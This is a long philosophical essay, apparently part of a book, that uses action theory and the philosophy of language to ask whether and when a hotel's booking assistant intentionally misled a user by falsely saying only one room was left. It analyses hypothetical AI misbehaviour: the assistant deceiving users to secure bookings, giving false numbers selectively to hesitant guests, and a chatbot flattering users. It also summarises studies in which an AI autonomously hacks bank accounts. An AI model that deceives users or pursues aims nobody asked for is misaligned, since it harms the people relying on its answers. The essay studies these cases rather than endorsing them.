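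Goldman draws the actions as a tree. The root is a *basic* action, which the agent does not do by doing anything else, such as John's moving his fingers. Playing the piano comes above it, and the tree then splits into waking Smith and putting Jones to sleep, since John did neither by doing the other. For the assistant, the nearest thing to a root is emitting tokens. Its tree splits above "gave the user the belief". One branch leads to misleading her, which requires the belief to be false, and another to securing the booking, which requires her to act on it.

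An act higher in the tree can be unintentional even when the act that generates it is intentional. In the handout's example, a person intentionally flips a switch and, because of a fault, sets the house on fire. The flipping generates the setting on fire, but only the flipping is intentional. So we can use a tree to identify which acts we need to assess for intent, but not to determine which of them were intentional.

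### One kiss, one throw

Moore complains that the many-actions view makes even the laziest of us very busy. If John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, she gets one kiss, not several. Goldman replies that being busy depends on effort, not on the number of actions. He also agrees that there is only one kiss. On his view, John's kissing Mary tenderly is a different action from his kissing Mary, but it is an instance of *kissing tenderly*, not a second instance of *kissing*.

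Anscombe thinks the demand for a total number of actions is confused. We can count the pies or the bicycles in a room, but we can't count the things in it until we know what sort of thing to count. Similarly, we can count kisses and explosions but not "actions". She suspects that Goldman and Jaegwon Kim, who holds a similar view of events, have "a different target" from hers. To illustrate, she imagines throwing two dice while people bet on two outcomes, "a 6 and a 5" and "a 6 on die A and a 5 on die B". A single throw can produce both, so someone who counts two outcomes doesn't contradict someone who counts one throw.

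Her complaint that they are arguing at cross-purposes seems right about counting. Both sides count one kiss, and both would count one message from the booking assistant. The complaint is less convincing about causes, because Goldman claims that his finer items, and not just the whole utterance, have causes and effects of their own. He mentions a theory that would recognise both kinds of item, but rejects it mainly because it is less economical.

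### When did the assistant mislead her?

Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a puzzle about time in "The Time of a Killing" (1971). If a man shoots a victim who dies hours later, then until the death we can say that he has shot the victim but not that he has killed him. Thomson took this as a reason to deny that the shooting is the killing.

Suppose the assistant sends its reply at 10:00, the user reads and believes it at 10:05, and she books at 10:30. At 10:02 the assistant has written the sentence but has not yet misled her. On the one-action view, however, its action was already over at 10:00. The description "misled the user" became true of that action at 10:05, and "secured the booking" at 10:30. Anscombe compares this to a man's becoming a grandfather, which depends on what someone else does and can happen after his death.

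It still sounds wrong to say that the assistant misled the user five minutes before she read the message. Irving Thalberg, Thomson and others avoid this with a third view, on which the larger action contains the smaller one. Misleading the user consists of writing the sentence and some of its effects, so it lasts from 10:00 to 10:05, and securing the booking lasts until 10:30. The writing is then neither identical to the misleading nor wholly separate from it. This *parts view* also handles the piano case, because John's putting Jones to sleep includes Jones's falling asleep, which did not wake Smith. It doesn't help with the loud "hello", where there is no later effect to add.

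The parts view also has an awkward consequence, which *By* calls "the problem of the acting dead". On this view, a queen who poisons a king and dies before he does is still killing him after her own death. Likewise, if the hotel's server shuts down this copy of the assistant at 10:01, the copy is still misleading the user at 10:04.

Many-actions theorists have usually said that a killing lasts until the death, but Goldman argues that they don't have to. A killing is a causing of death, and we can plausibly say that the causing happens when the killer pulls the trigger. The killing and the trigger-pulling could then be simultaneous without being identical. Goldman thinks the time of the killing is rather indeterminate. *By* reports Kenneth Silver's view that "kill" is vague between the deed, the death and the process that connects them. "Mislead" seems vague in the same way. An investigator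 who records that the assistant sent the message at 10:00 and that the user believed it at 10:05 has left out no fact about when the assistant misled her.

### What people say when asked

Goldman meant his theory to capture common sense, and Ulatowski tested whether people count actions in one consistent way. He randomly assigned 75 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes to read one of two stories based on Anscombe's man at the pump. In one story, Smith learns that the water contains poison, says he doesn't care and just wants to earn his pay, and keeps pumping, and the people in the house die. In the other, the people have severe infections and the water contains an antibiotic. Smith is just as indifferent, and they recover. Ulatowski then asked whether Smith's operating the pump was "the same thing" as his poisoning (or saving) the inhabitants, or whether the two were distinct.

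Of the students who read about the poison, 61% said the two were the same thing, while 87% of those who read about the antibiotic said they were distinct. The difference was statistically significant, χ²(1, *N* = 75) = 17.613, *p* < .001, but the study used one pair of stories and students from one university. The wording may also have affected the answers, because someone who says that pumping poison is "the same thing" as poisoning people may mean that it is just as bad, which is a judgement about blame rather than the number of actions.

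A pilot study on timing is harder to interpret. In its stories, a city councillor votes in a closed session, and citizens learn of his vote a week later. Participants agreed more strongly that he offended the citizens when he voted (mean 5.0) than that he excited them when he voted (mean 2.75). But in the story with the excited citizens, he votes *against* a proposal, while the statement participants rated, as Ulatowski prints it, describes him as voting *for* it. Anyone who noticed the mismatch had a reason to disagree that was unrelated to timing.

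Ulatowski (2012) concluded that people distinguish actions differently depending on how good or bad the outcomes are, and *The Identities of Action* (Ulatowski 2026) develops this conclusion into a book. *Call* (Bauer 2026), an announcement of a symposium on the book, gives its thesis that people group actions with bad consequences with the act they came from but treat actions with good consequences as separate from it. If that is right, asking a panel whether writing the sentence and misleading the user were "the same act" is a poor way to start an inquiry into intent, because the harm to the user may influence the answer.

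### Translating between the views

Carl Ginet, whom Ulatowski quotes, thinks that no other significant question in the philosophy of action depends on this dispute. For intent verdicts he is nearly right, because there is a simple rule for moving from one view to the other. If D is a true description of what an agent did, then

the agent's action is intentional under D (one-action view) if and only if the agent's action of D-ing is intentional (many-actions view).

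Both sides can also use the neutral sentence "the agent D-ed intentionally". In Goldman's terms, "The assistant's action was intentional under 'wrote a sentence' but not under 'misled the user'" becomes "The assistant's writing a sentence was intentional, but its misleading the user was not." The same evidence supports both. Davidson's criterion of agency becomes the requirement that at least one action on the tree be intentional.

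Hamlet's killing the man behind the arras and his killing Polonius are a harder case, because they involve the same agent, the same kind of deed and the same victim. Goldman mentions two ways to treat such pairs. If different descriptions of the victim produce different actions, the rule works, but Hamlet has performed two killings with one thrust and the objection about Mary's kiss applies again. If the victim counts only once however we describe him, as on Kim's version of the view, there is one killing. That killing is intentional under one description and not under the other, so the many-actions theorist needs the phrase "under a description" after all. The theorist has to accept one of these consequences, but can state the verdict about intent either way.

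The views differ more when somebody has to count, date or explain what happened. In a case that Goldman discusses with Moore, Smith kills both Jones and Long with one shot. Smith has done more wrong than if he had killed only Jones, but on the one-action view he performed one action. Moore answers that this action belongs to two wrongful types, *killing Jones* and *killing Long*. Goldman says more directly that Smith committed two offences because he performed two killings. But Goldman's view also produces too many actions, since it counts killing Jones and killing Jones with a gun separately. So he needs a further rule against punishing someone for both a greater offence and a lesser one that it includes, when a single basic act generated both.

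A regulator that fines the hotel "per violation" has the same problem. The assistant's single message may break both a rule against false statements and a rule against pressure selling. If the hotel posts the message as a notice, it may also mislead two users. Neither view of action determines whether the regulator should count messages, users or broken rules, so the regulation has to define what counts as one violation.

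According to Goldman, courts date a killing at the basic action when asking whether the killer had the intent to kill at the time, but at the death when applying a limitation period. Suppose that at 10:02 the hotel withdraws its instruction to fill rooms. The withdrawal doesn't change what the assistant was aiming at, because that aim had to guide the writing, and the assistant finished writing at 10:00. Dating the misleading at 10:05, when the assistant was no longer under the instruction, doesn't affect this. The time when the user formed the false belief matters for her loss.

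The choice of view also affects how an investigator reports causes. The user's question caused the assistant to answer, and the instruction to fill rooms may have caused it to write "one" when it would otherwise have written "four". On the many-actions view, these are causes of two different actions, answering her and telling her that one room was left. If an investigator who holds the one-action view says only that the instruction "caused the action", it is unclear whether the assistant would otherwise have stayed silent or given the right number. The investigator can make this clear, without counting a second action, by saying that the instruction caused the assistant to write "one" rather than "four".

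## How far an action reaches into its effects: Feinberg's accordion effect

Four of the seven descriptions in the booking table, from the user's belief to her extra cost, include something that happened after the assistant had finished writing. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, called our habit of describing actions by their effects the *accordion effect*. In his example from "Action and Responsibility" (1965), Peter turns a key and opens a door. This startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter turned the key, opened the door, startled Paul or killed him. Like an accordion, our description of what Peter did can be squeezed down to a movement of his hand or stretched to include Paul's death.

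Feinberg sometimes writes as if the action itself grew longer. Davidson objects that events covering different periods of time can't be the same event, and he and Ruth Macklin hold that only the description expands. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, is unsure that Feinberg disagreed, since Feinberg also called the effect a feature of language. Goldman could also use the accordion effect to move up the causal branches of his tree, so the effect doesn't depend on how many actions there are.

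### Five ways to hold something responsible

Feinberg was responding to H. L. A. Hart, who had argued in 1949 that we use sentences about what people did mainly to ascribe responsibility. Critics objected that this account fits only offences and poor performance. Feinberg wanted to show that it also fits ordinary, blameless actions, and he distinguished five kinds of ascription.

| Kind of ascription | What it claims | Booking example |
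|---|---|---|
| Causality | One thing caused another | The stale record was responsible for the wrong number |
| Causal agency | An agent did something that involves causing an effect | The assistant misled the user |
| Simple agency | An agent did something without doing anything else first | The assistant emitted tokens |
| Fault | What the agent did was wrong or defective | The assistant should have given the number in the record |
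| Liability | Somebody must pay or take the penalty | The hotel owes the user the difference |

We use the accordion effect to ascribe causal agency. "Peter killed Paul" implies that something Peter did caused Paul's death, even though it doesn't contain the word "cause". Everyone agrees that naming a cause ascribes responsibility in one sense, so "Peter killed Paul" ascribes responsibility in that sense even if Peter did nothing wrong and owes nobody anything. Simple actions contain no such causal claim, which is why Feinberg said that we can't play the accordion with them. *Causing Things and Doing Things* finds a similar assumption in Hart's later work with A. M. Honoré, that we understand some basic kinds of action without any notion of causing.

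Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that Feinberg's list of ten or eleven senses of responsibility, developed over several essays, could be much shorter. He also thinks that Feinberg misplaced the most basic sense, the ability to answer "Why did you do that?" with a justification or an excuse. That question is close to Anscombe's. Ascribing causal agency to someone doesn't settle whether they have this ability, since a deluded person can break a window and have no intelligible reason to give.

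Michael Bratman found Feinberg's version of the effect oddly dependent on vocabulary. Feinberg requires a specific causal verb, such as "kill" for causing death, and doesn't count "Peter caused Paul's death" as an instance. John Atwell pointed out that some effects have no such verb, since a driver who runs a stop light and causes an accident has not "accidented" anybody. Fockner explains the restriction by Feinberg's purpose. Feinberg started from finished sentences and looked for causal claims implicit in them, and a sentence with "caused" in it already makes its causal claim explicit.

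English has many suitable verbs. In *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, Schwenkler and Sievers discuss a list of Anscombe's that includes "scrape", "push", "burn" and "knock over". "Mislead" belongs with them, but English has no single verb for making somebody miss a cheaper hotel. On Davidson's version, an agent causes what his actions cause, so no such verb is needed. This makes his version more useful for judging AI outputs, since an investigator shouldn't overlook a harm just because English lacks a word for it.

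### Storms and bricks

Davidson noticed that we don't stretch descriptions this way for everything that has effects. If Jones swings a bat, and the bat hits a ball that breaks a window, then Jones broke the window. We don't say that the bat broke it, although the bat's movement caused the breakage. Davidson therefore suggested that the accordion effect is a mark of agency. We can test whether an event was somebody's action by asking whether its effects count as things he did. Suppose a naval officer presses a button to call a steward with tea, and the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the *Bismarck* is then something the officer did. If a wave had thrown him against the button, the ship would still have sunk, but we wouldn't count the sinking as something he did.

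One objection is that bricks and storms break windows too, though neither is an agent. Davidson replies that "the brick broke the window" is short for saying that the brick's movement caused the breakage. But he also treats "the agent caused the death" as short for "something the agent did caused the death". The two sentences then differ only in that one of the causes was an action, which is what the test was supposed to tell us. We also describe storms by their distant effects. If a storm brings down a tree, the tree cuts a power line and the food in a freezer thaws, we can say that the storm ruined the food.

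Some philosophers reject the shorthand reading for people. *Agents and their Actions* describes a deep division between those who explain agency by causal relations between events and "agent causalists", who hold that an agent's freely causing something can't be reduced to one event causing another. If the agent causalists are right, Peter differs from a storm, though the sentences about what each caused may not show it. Davidson conceded that his test works only in some cases and doesn't explain what makes a simple action an action.

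We can't infer that the assistant is an agent from how natural "the assistant misled her" sounds, because "the departure board misled the passengers" also sounds natural. The contrast between the officer who wanted tea and the officer thrown by the wave is more useful, but to apply it we must first know whether the output was intentional under some description, which is Davidson's criterion of agency.

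### What was done and what was meant

The officer who wanted tea did sink the *Bismarck*, and nobody would say that he meant to. Once an agent has done one thing on purpose, each effect gives us another true description of what he did, and his intentions play no further part in the inference. The first of these two arguments is valid, and the second is not:

1. A did X, and A's doing X caused Y. Therefore A caused Y.
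2. A did X intentionally, and A's doing X caused Y. Therefore A caused Y intentionally.

One of Davidson's examples is a slip of the tongue. A man says "your bat is on hackwards" and offends his companion. Saying those words and offending his companion are both things he did, though he may have intended neither.

If the assistant acts at all, we can stretch the description of its action to include the user's loss in both the original booking case and the stale-record variant, so "the assistant cost the user money" is true in both. A headline such as "Hotel AI costs guests thousands" could accurately report either case, although many readers would take it to describe a scheme.

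A stretched description can also hide what matters. In a case that J. J. C. Smart discussed in 1956, a mob is about to lynch five men chosen at random, and a sheriff prevents this by framing one man and having him executed. "The sheriff saved four lives" is true, but anyone who heard only that would badly misunderstand what he did. A monthly report that the assistant "secured 400 bookings" could mislead the hotel's owners in the same way, because it includes the effect but omits the false sentence that produced it.

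### When somebody else chooses

Atwell also showed that a person can help to cause something without having done it. If Jenkins tells the head of a company about Murphy's excellent record and Murphy gets a promotion, Jenkins helped to cause the promotion, but he did not promote Murphy, because he had no authority to. If Jones threatens Smith until Smith breaks a window, Smith broke the window and Jones didn't. Macklin concluded more generally that when a second person acts intentionally, the act is that person's, even if somebody else caused it. Davidson accepts this for some verbs. He holds that if Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones has not shot Clifford, but Davidson leaves open whether Jones has killed him.

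In *Causation in the Law*, Hart and Honoré set a limit that applies to causes as well as verbs. We readily trace a harm back to a person's voluntary act, but we are reluctant to trace it through that act to an earlier cause. In their example, A throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken and starts a small fire. As the fire is dying, B deliberately pours petrol on it, and the forest burns down. We say that B, not A, caused the forest fire, because B's act was free, deliberate and informed.

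Feinberg called this the "voluntary intervention principle" and criticised it in his essay "Causing Voluntary Actions". His criticism is plausible, since a hotel that halves its prices surely causes some bookings, even though the guests choose freely and know what they are doing. But the principle does explain why criminal law needs a separate category of accomplice. Sanford Kadish argued in 1985 that someone who gets another person to commit a crime does not usually commit it himself, because the other person's voluntary act intervenes. I would treat the principle as a strong presumption that may not hold when the second person's choice is easy to predict or steer.

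Deception weakens the limit because a deceived person does not make an informed choice. Suppose that in the forest example A tells B that the can holds water, and B pours it on the flames to put them out. Pouring the petrol is still B's own free action, but we now trace the forest fire back to A, and we can include the forest's destruction in the description of what A did.

A deceived person is still an agent. Gardner contrasts two ways in which A's hitting B can lead to B's knocking C over. In one, B falls on C, and B's reasons have nothing to do with it. In the other, the blow provokes B, who mistakes C for A and knocks him down. This second B can explain himself, although his explanation rests on a mistake. Like him, the hotel's user acted for a reason when she booked, and part of that reason was false. People seem to make some allowance for deception. Murray and Lombrozo, in *Effects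 of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, replicated earlier findings that participants hold a manipulated person less responsible for what she does.

### The user, the tool and the hotel

Suppose the assistant had written "Four rooms are left", and the user had booked at once. She would still have missed the cheaper hotel, but she would have chosen with accurate information about the rooms, and most of us would say the extra cost resulted from her decision. When the assistant writes "one", she bases her decision on the false sentence. The booking is still her act, so it would be wrong to say that the assistant booked the room. But "secured the booking" and "cost her money" are true of what the assistant did. Both descriptions are also true in the stale-record variant, because her choice is no better informed there.

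Many assistants can also operate other software by writing commands in a set format, which a program then carries out. Suppose a user asks for a booking on Friday night, and the assistant writes a command that books Saturday and charges her card. Nobody makes a further choice after the command is written and before the card is charged, and the booking program is no more an intervening agent than the ball that Jones hit. If the assistant acts at all, "booked the wrong night" describes its own action, though it may have done so unintentionally, for instance because it confused the dates.

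The hotel might require a member of staff to approve each command. If her screen shows both the user's request and the command, and she still approves the wrong night, her choice keeps the assistant's action from extending to the charge. If the screen shows only the assistant's summary, "Friday, as requested", she doesn't know the night is wrong, just as the man who thinks the can holds water doesn't know what is in it. An approval step therefore limits how far the assistant's action reaches only if the person approving can check the command against the request.

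The hotel is the *deployer*, the business that puts the model to use, and its share depends partly on what it asked for. It might have told the model "End every message with 'Only one room is left at this price,'" or it might have said "Press for bookings."

With the first instruction, the hotel chose the words and misled the user through the assistant, much as it might have with a printed sign. The assistant may have misled her too, because the same effect can be included in the descriptions of two agents' actions. Someone who dictates an insulting letter and the secretary who knowingly sends it can both have offended the recipient. If the hotel knew the line was false on most days and wanted guests to believe it, its act was intentional under the description "misled the user", whatever we conclude about the assistant.

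With the second instruction, the hotel set the aim and the assistant supplied the false number. If a human clerk had decided to lie, Hart and Honoré would trace the guest's false belief to the clerk, even if the employer had to pay, which is a question of liability in Feinberg's sense. Whether we should trace the user's false belief to the assistant depends on whether it made anything like a free and informed choice. If it did, the deception may be mainly its own. If it didn't, no choice comes between the hotel's instruction and the user's false belief, so the description of what the hotel did includes causing that belief. The hotel can't consistently say both that the assistant merely predicts text and that the lie was the assistant's doing.

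How far the hotel's action reaches does not determine what the hotel intended. The manager who wrote "Press for bookings" may have had cheerful reminders in mind. If so, the hotel intentionally pressed for bookings but unintentionally misled the user. It is harder to call the misleading unintentional once the manager has read transcripts containing false numbers and left the instruction in place.

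### How people divide the causing

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people assign causes in chains like these, using five online studies with participants from the UK and the US. In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and how far it could foresee the outcome, and also rated how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

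In the first study, 50 participants rated the AI's causality at 80.4 on average and the user's at 42.2. The second study varied who chose what, and just over 50 people read each version.

| Version of the story | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
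| AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The first version is a case of misuse, and the other two are cases of misalignment, in which the AI pursues something no person asked for or uses means no person chose. Participants rated the user who ordered the hacking as a greater cause than the AI, although the AI was closer to the damage. When the AI chose the means, participants rated it higher, but they still gave the user a rating of about 50. The ratings did not differ significantly when the AI also chose the aim.

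These results fit the contrast between the hotel's two instructions, with the hotel in Brown's place. The fit is loose, because none of the studies included a deployer or a deceived user. The wording may also have widened the gap between the versions, since Brown is "a malicious user" in the story where he orders the hacking and "a user" in the others. Participants also read that the AI "decided, autonomously", so they did not have to judge whether it had decided anything. The ratings show how people assign causes once they accept that description, so they are not evidence that an AI acts intentionally.

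The third study, with 160 participants, swapped the roles. When the AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the bank, the human's causality rating rose above 90 and the AI's fell below 30. A human who had made the same request of an AI was rated 50.9. This is roughly what Hart and Honoré would predict if people regard a human's choice as a more complete break in the causal chain than an AI's. But the first party also changed from a human to an AI, and people may be reluctant to treat an AI's request as a cause. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human as the greater cause in either role.

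The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company had found in testing that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, and its rating was not significantly lower when it had skipped the tests. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against the idea of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does. But the evidence is about whom people tend to hold responsible, and there could still be a gap in law or morality.

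In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78.4 for causality and the language model 68.7. This counts against treating the tool as a passive instrument, although the story did say that it acted "autonomously". The user received 25.0, about half his rating for the same request in the second study. If people judge deployers the same way, a hotel could look less responsible for its guests' losses just by describing its assistant as a language model with a booking tool attached.

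## What a language model does when it answers: three views

Whether the booking assistant acts at all, and under which descriptions, depends on what a language model does when it answers a question. On one view, it only produces text. Frankish thinks it does one further thing on purpose, which is to play a conversational game. On a third view, it asserts things or comes close to asserting them. On all three views, the user formed a false belief and paid too much. The views differ on how many of the descriptions between "emitted a string of tokens" and "cost the user money" could apply to something the assistant did on purpose.

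### Text and nothing more

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned researchers against saying that language models "know" or "believe" things. If we give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it will probably add "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan holds that we have really asked it which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, rather than who walked on the Moon. We ask the same kind of question when we type "Twinkle twinkle" and get "little star". The words "twinkle twinkle little" don't state a fact, so all anyone can know is that they go together. Likewise, a model does not know where Burundi is just because it gives "Burundi" a high probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is".

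Shanahan also denied that a simple question-answering system has any intention to communicate. When Alice asks Bob about Rwanda, Bob understands that a person has asked him something and that his answer will affect what she believes. He also has some idea of what she wants to know. The system understands none of this, not even that somebody is there.

These claims were about the systems of 2022, and Shanahan left open whether some system built on a language model could have beliefs or intentions. He separated the bare model, which only predicts sequences, from the larger system around it. He thought that ascribing beliefs to the bare model was a category mistake, but that ascribing them to a whole system made sense, even if it was usually false. He also thought that a system with beliefs must be able to revise them in response to evidence from the world. The booking assistant has a little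 of this ability, because it looks up the hotel's records. Shanahan found talk of belief more compelling for a system that regularly consulted a source such as Wikipedia, but he still urged caution, because such a system does not share a world with us as other speakers do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for the stronger conclusion that language models' outputs have no meaning, however fluent they are. They reason that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

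The case for the first premise starts from ambiguity. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she has said something about an animal or about sports equipment. The assistant's sentence "Only one room is left at this price" is also ambiguous, because "left" could mean "remaining" or "on the left-hand side", and "this price" could refer to different prices. If a clerk said it, the clerk's intentions would settle both. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to words that don't seem ambiguous, because a speaker's intentions also determine which variety of a language she is speaking. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean the luggage space of a car in Britain. They don't require a speaker to think about any of this, only that her thought about the animal, for example, explains why she used the word "bat".

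They give four reasons for the second premise. Software cuts text into tokens for efficiency, so the pieces often aren't units of meaning. The model receives the same vector (a list of numbers) for "bat" whichever sense the writer meant. The same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its input as language. Finally, developers train the model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the missing token.

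The reason about vectors is the weakest. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that older systems gave "bank" one fixed vector, but a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, repeatedly adjusts each word's vector to fit the words around it. "Bank" therefore ends up with different vectors in a sentence about a river and a sentence about a loan. This means something inside the model does separate the two senses, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that the vectors aren't *about* rivers and loans.

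Their argument about chance is better. A person looking for words considers options that all express what she wants to say, but a model may choose among tokens that lead to different answers. If "one" is only somewhat likelier than "four", the same assistant with the same record will tell some users that one room is left and others that four are. A clerk who had decided what to say would not vary like this. The argument would be much weaker, though, if the probability of "one" were 0.99.

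Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but quite different meanings. If its members wrote texts with the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on those texts would have the same network and give the same outputs as one trained on ours. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that meaning makes no difference to what a model produces.

An opponent can accept this and say that the outputs would mean something else in that community. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the words a model learns from have a history of use, which determines what they refer to. In their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she knows nothing else about him. When she repeats the claim she is wrong, because Gödel proved it, but she is still talking about Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye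 reply that Lucy at least intends to use the name as others use it, and they think a model can't have that intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why chatbots nevertheless seem to make sense, and can even teach us things, by pointing to what we do as readers. We treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it, as we might treat a sentence that an ant happened to trace in the sand. They call the meaning we supply "ersatz meaning". On this account, the assistant told the user nothing, but she read its text as English, believed that one room was left, and booked. The description "misled the user" can still be true, since a mirage also misleads people, but "asserted that one room was left" is false.

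Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out the dispute as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them intends to communicate.
3. Chatbots do not intend to communicate.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for people as well as machines. Someone who means to say "racket" may say "bat" by mistake, and she has still said "bat", with its usual meaning. Stone and Stojnić hold that an automatic process selects an item from our mental vocabulary, and that the word we utter depends on which item it selects and on that item's history back through other speakers to whoever coined the word. They see a comparable process in a language model, which learns from text with such a history.

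They also point out that critics' objections to chatbots depend on the outputs meaning something. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT about her essays, it praised lines she had never written. We can call that praise false only if it made a claim.

If this is right, "Only one room is left" is a false English sentence, but it doesn't follow that the assistant asserted it. A sign can have a wrong number on it without asserting anything. Stone and Stojnić set aside whether a chatbot means what its sentences mean. Grindrod, who also thinks the outputs are meaningful, sets aside which speech acts a model performs.

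Stone and Stojnić even accept the third claim, partly because developers train chatbots to maximise the score from a "reward model", a program that rates texts. Nothing guarantees that this program will favour texts that convey any particular claim. It might give high scores to the word "yes". If a user asks, "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P," a flattering chatbot could reply "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right.

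### One purpose and no others

Frankish also denies that language models want to communicate, but he thinks they act on purpose. Writing about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, he deliberately chose the kind of theory most likely to credit them with minds. "Deep" theories treat beliefs and desires as internal states that represent the world and cause what we do, while "shallow" theories treat them as dispositions of the whole system, rather like character traits. Frankish uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's shallow theory. On this theory, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them, and if no simpler method would do as well. We shouldn't ascribe more than the predictions require. A thermostat may count as wanting something to stay within limits, but not as having beliefs about rooms, since it can't tell a room from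 anything else.

To see whether a language model has beliefs in this sense, Frankish asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, where the novelist Balzac married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and which town Sally should visit to see where Balzac, her favourite author, married. The answers all fitted the first one. If we knew only that the program was built to hold conversations, we could predict that it would write something suitable, but to predict what it would write, we would have to assume that it believed Balzac married in Berdychiv. The belief was not entirely stable, since in another trial ChatGPT answered "Paris".

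We could question the booking assistant in the same way, by asking whether three friends could each have a room. If its other answers are consistent with four rooms being free, we have the same grounds for saying it believes there are four.

Desires are harder to find. Dennett's method is to ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. We need one another's help to survive, so it makes sense that we want to inform, warn and persuade. Frankish finds no such need in a language model, which does not maintain or reproduce itself and whose network stays the same whatever people type into it. He concludes that it has no desire to inform anybody. But beliefs don't lead to action without some desire, so he has to find another motive or give up the idea that the model acts on purpose.

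Frankish compares a language model to a chess computer. The computer doesn't enjoy chess or play to pass the time, yet we can predict its moves by treating it as trying to play well. The simplest motive that fits is a desire to play chess. Frankish thinks a language model similarly wants to play what he calls the *chat game*. The single player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply with text that would be cooperative in a human conversation. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, he takes this to mean that the reply should be informative, truthful or well supported, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules for one session, for instance by asking for fiction or verse.

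Predicting the next word might seem a more obvious goal, and it is the only one that Hattiangadi and Schoubye would consider. Frankish objects that this interpretation is almost useless, though he doesn't claim it is false, since two interpretations can both fit a system's behaviour. To predict the Balzac answers from a desire to predict the next word, we would have to ascribe to the model many detailed beliefs about which words follow which in that exact context. We would do little better than if we treated the model as a device built to continue text. If we interpret it as playing the chat game, we can predict roughly what it will say from its beliefs about Balzac.

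On this account, the assistant's output was intentional under "made a move in the chat game", and also under "wrote an English sentence", since that is how it made the move. It was not intentional under "asserted that one room was left", because the assistant asserted nothing. The move was poor because it broke the rule of truthfulness, unless the hotel had changed the rules. An instruction such as "Press for bookings" might do this, as a request for fiction would. But the user could not have known that she was reading anything other than a plain answer. Frankish himself warns that people may mistake the game for real cooperation, and that others may exploit their mistake.

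Two of his conclusions go further than his argument supports. He holds that language models perform no perlocutionary acts, Austin's term for what a speaker does *by* saying something, although their outputs cause belief, alarm and comfort. But if making a move is an action, then on Davidson's view the assistant also did whatever the move caused, whether or not it intended to, and that could include misleading the user.

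Frankish also infers too quickly that a system without needs has no other desires. A chess computer needs nothing, yet he follows Dennett in predicting its play by asking whether it wants to take our bishop. He allows a language model such subordinate desires only for particular pieces of text. Suppose the assistant gives the false number only to users who hesitate, and the right number to anyone who has already booked. A desire to get bookings would explain this pattern, but a desire to play the chat game would not. By Dennett's rule, we would then have to ascribe the desire to get bookings, whether or not the assistant needs anything.

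### Assertion by rules and commitments

The most generous view is that language models are speakers like us. Stone and Stojnić discuss a forthcoming book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who call this the "Whole Hog Thesis". On this thesis, ChatGPT has beliefs and desires, and it asserts, asks and commands. Cappelen and Dever think our everyday judgements about chatbots are reliable enough that philosophers should revise theories built around human minds. Stone and Stojnić complain that the book doesn't explain what ChatGPT's intention to communicate would consist in.

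Other philosophers explain assertion without requiring such an intention. On some accounts, an utterance is an assertion because certain rules apply to it. One proposed rule is to assert only what you believe, and another is to assert only what you have proper justification for. Someone who breaks the rule has still asserted something, just as a driver who breaks the speed limit is still driving. On Robert Brandom's account, to assert something is to commit yourself to defending it if challenged, and to entitle others to rely on it.

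A bored hotel clerk who says "One room left" may have no desire to inform anyone, but he has still asserted that one room is left. So a lack of communicative desires need not rule out assertion on these accounts, though it does for Frankish.

But the rules and commitments have to apply to the assistant. *AI Assertion*, by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, requires that the system's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the people who deal with the system be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn think a model trained only to predict text fails the first condition. Further training for accuracy may help it meet that condition, but they think it still fails the second. A clerk who keeps giving false numbers loses his guests' trust and perhaps his job, and he has reason to care about both. A guest can complain to the booking assistant, and it may write an apology,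 but it will answer the next guest just as before.

Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2026), in *Chatting with Bots*, find serious considerations on both sides and propose an in-between category, proto-assertion. They draw on how children come to assert things. A toddler who points and says "dog" has told us something, and we can rely on it or correct it, but we wouldn't hold her responsible for it as we would an adult. If the assistant proto-asserted that one room was left, the user had some reason to rely on its sentence, but calling the assistant a liar might be as inappropriate as calling the toddler one.

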